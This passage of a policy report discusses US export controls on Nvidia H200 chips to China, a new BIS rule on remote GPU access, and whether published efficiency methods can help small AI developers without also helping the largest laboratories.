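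Technopolis News reported that China refused most of the H200s, and quoted a researcher who said Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chips. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast.

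Two days later, a BIS rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

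The threshold equals about 760 H200s. That is enough for a run like MiniMax-M1's, which used 512 H800s, but far too few for one like Beam's. The threshold counts arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, so a Chinese developer could generate more within the limit by renting chips with faster memory. The H200, for example, has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but reads memory about 1.4 times as fast. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres that operate as a unified whole. It may be unclear whether distributed RL fits that definition, because its generators need only occasional contact with the trainer.

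In early December 2026, the US still officially allows some H200 sales, but Nvidia isn't making them, and Chinese developers face new limits on renting chips abroad. We can't tell from this episode how much inference chips help to build frontier models, because China turned down many of the chips it could have bought and its developers used others that the rules were meant to keep from them.

### Whether small developers can keep a method to themselves

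Once a method for making generation cheaper is public, it is very hard to ensure that it helps universities and start-ups but not the largest laboratories. A licence can restrict the use of code, but a laboratory can read the paper and write its own version, increasingly with coding agents. A patent could cover the method itself, but outsiders would struggle to detect its use in a private training run.

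Published methods have moved from smaller models to larger ones. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with a maths model of 7 billion weights, and a year later used it to train R1, which has 671 billion. The method of merging specialist teachers also spread from Xiaomi to OpenAI. Knowledge moves less freely from leading developers to followers. Pilz and colleagues noted that frontier developers had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models, and that efficiency methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs. Leaders can therefore combine followers' published methods with their own secret ones.

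A method might still benefit only small developers for technical reasons. One that fits a model onto a single cheap chip does little for a trillion-weight model spread across dozens of chips. But leading developers also run small models, as draft models, as graders and to rewrite text for pre-training. If a method doubled the speed of small models only, a developer rewriting 30% of Beam's pre-training text would save about 108,000 GPU-hours. That is only 3% of the GPU-hours Beam's pre-training took, but several times the compute of a typical academic RL project.

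Many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and few have a published test at scale. The largest developers are best placed to test them at scale, since a trial run costs a tiny part of their research budget. Conversely, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that improvements which grow with scale may look modest in small experiments, so a 5% saving on an 8-billion-weight model could be larger on a model with a trillion weights.
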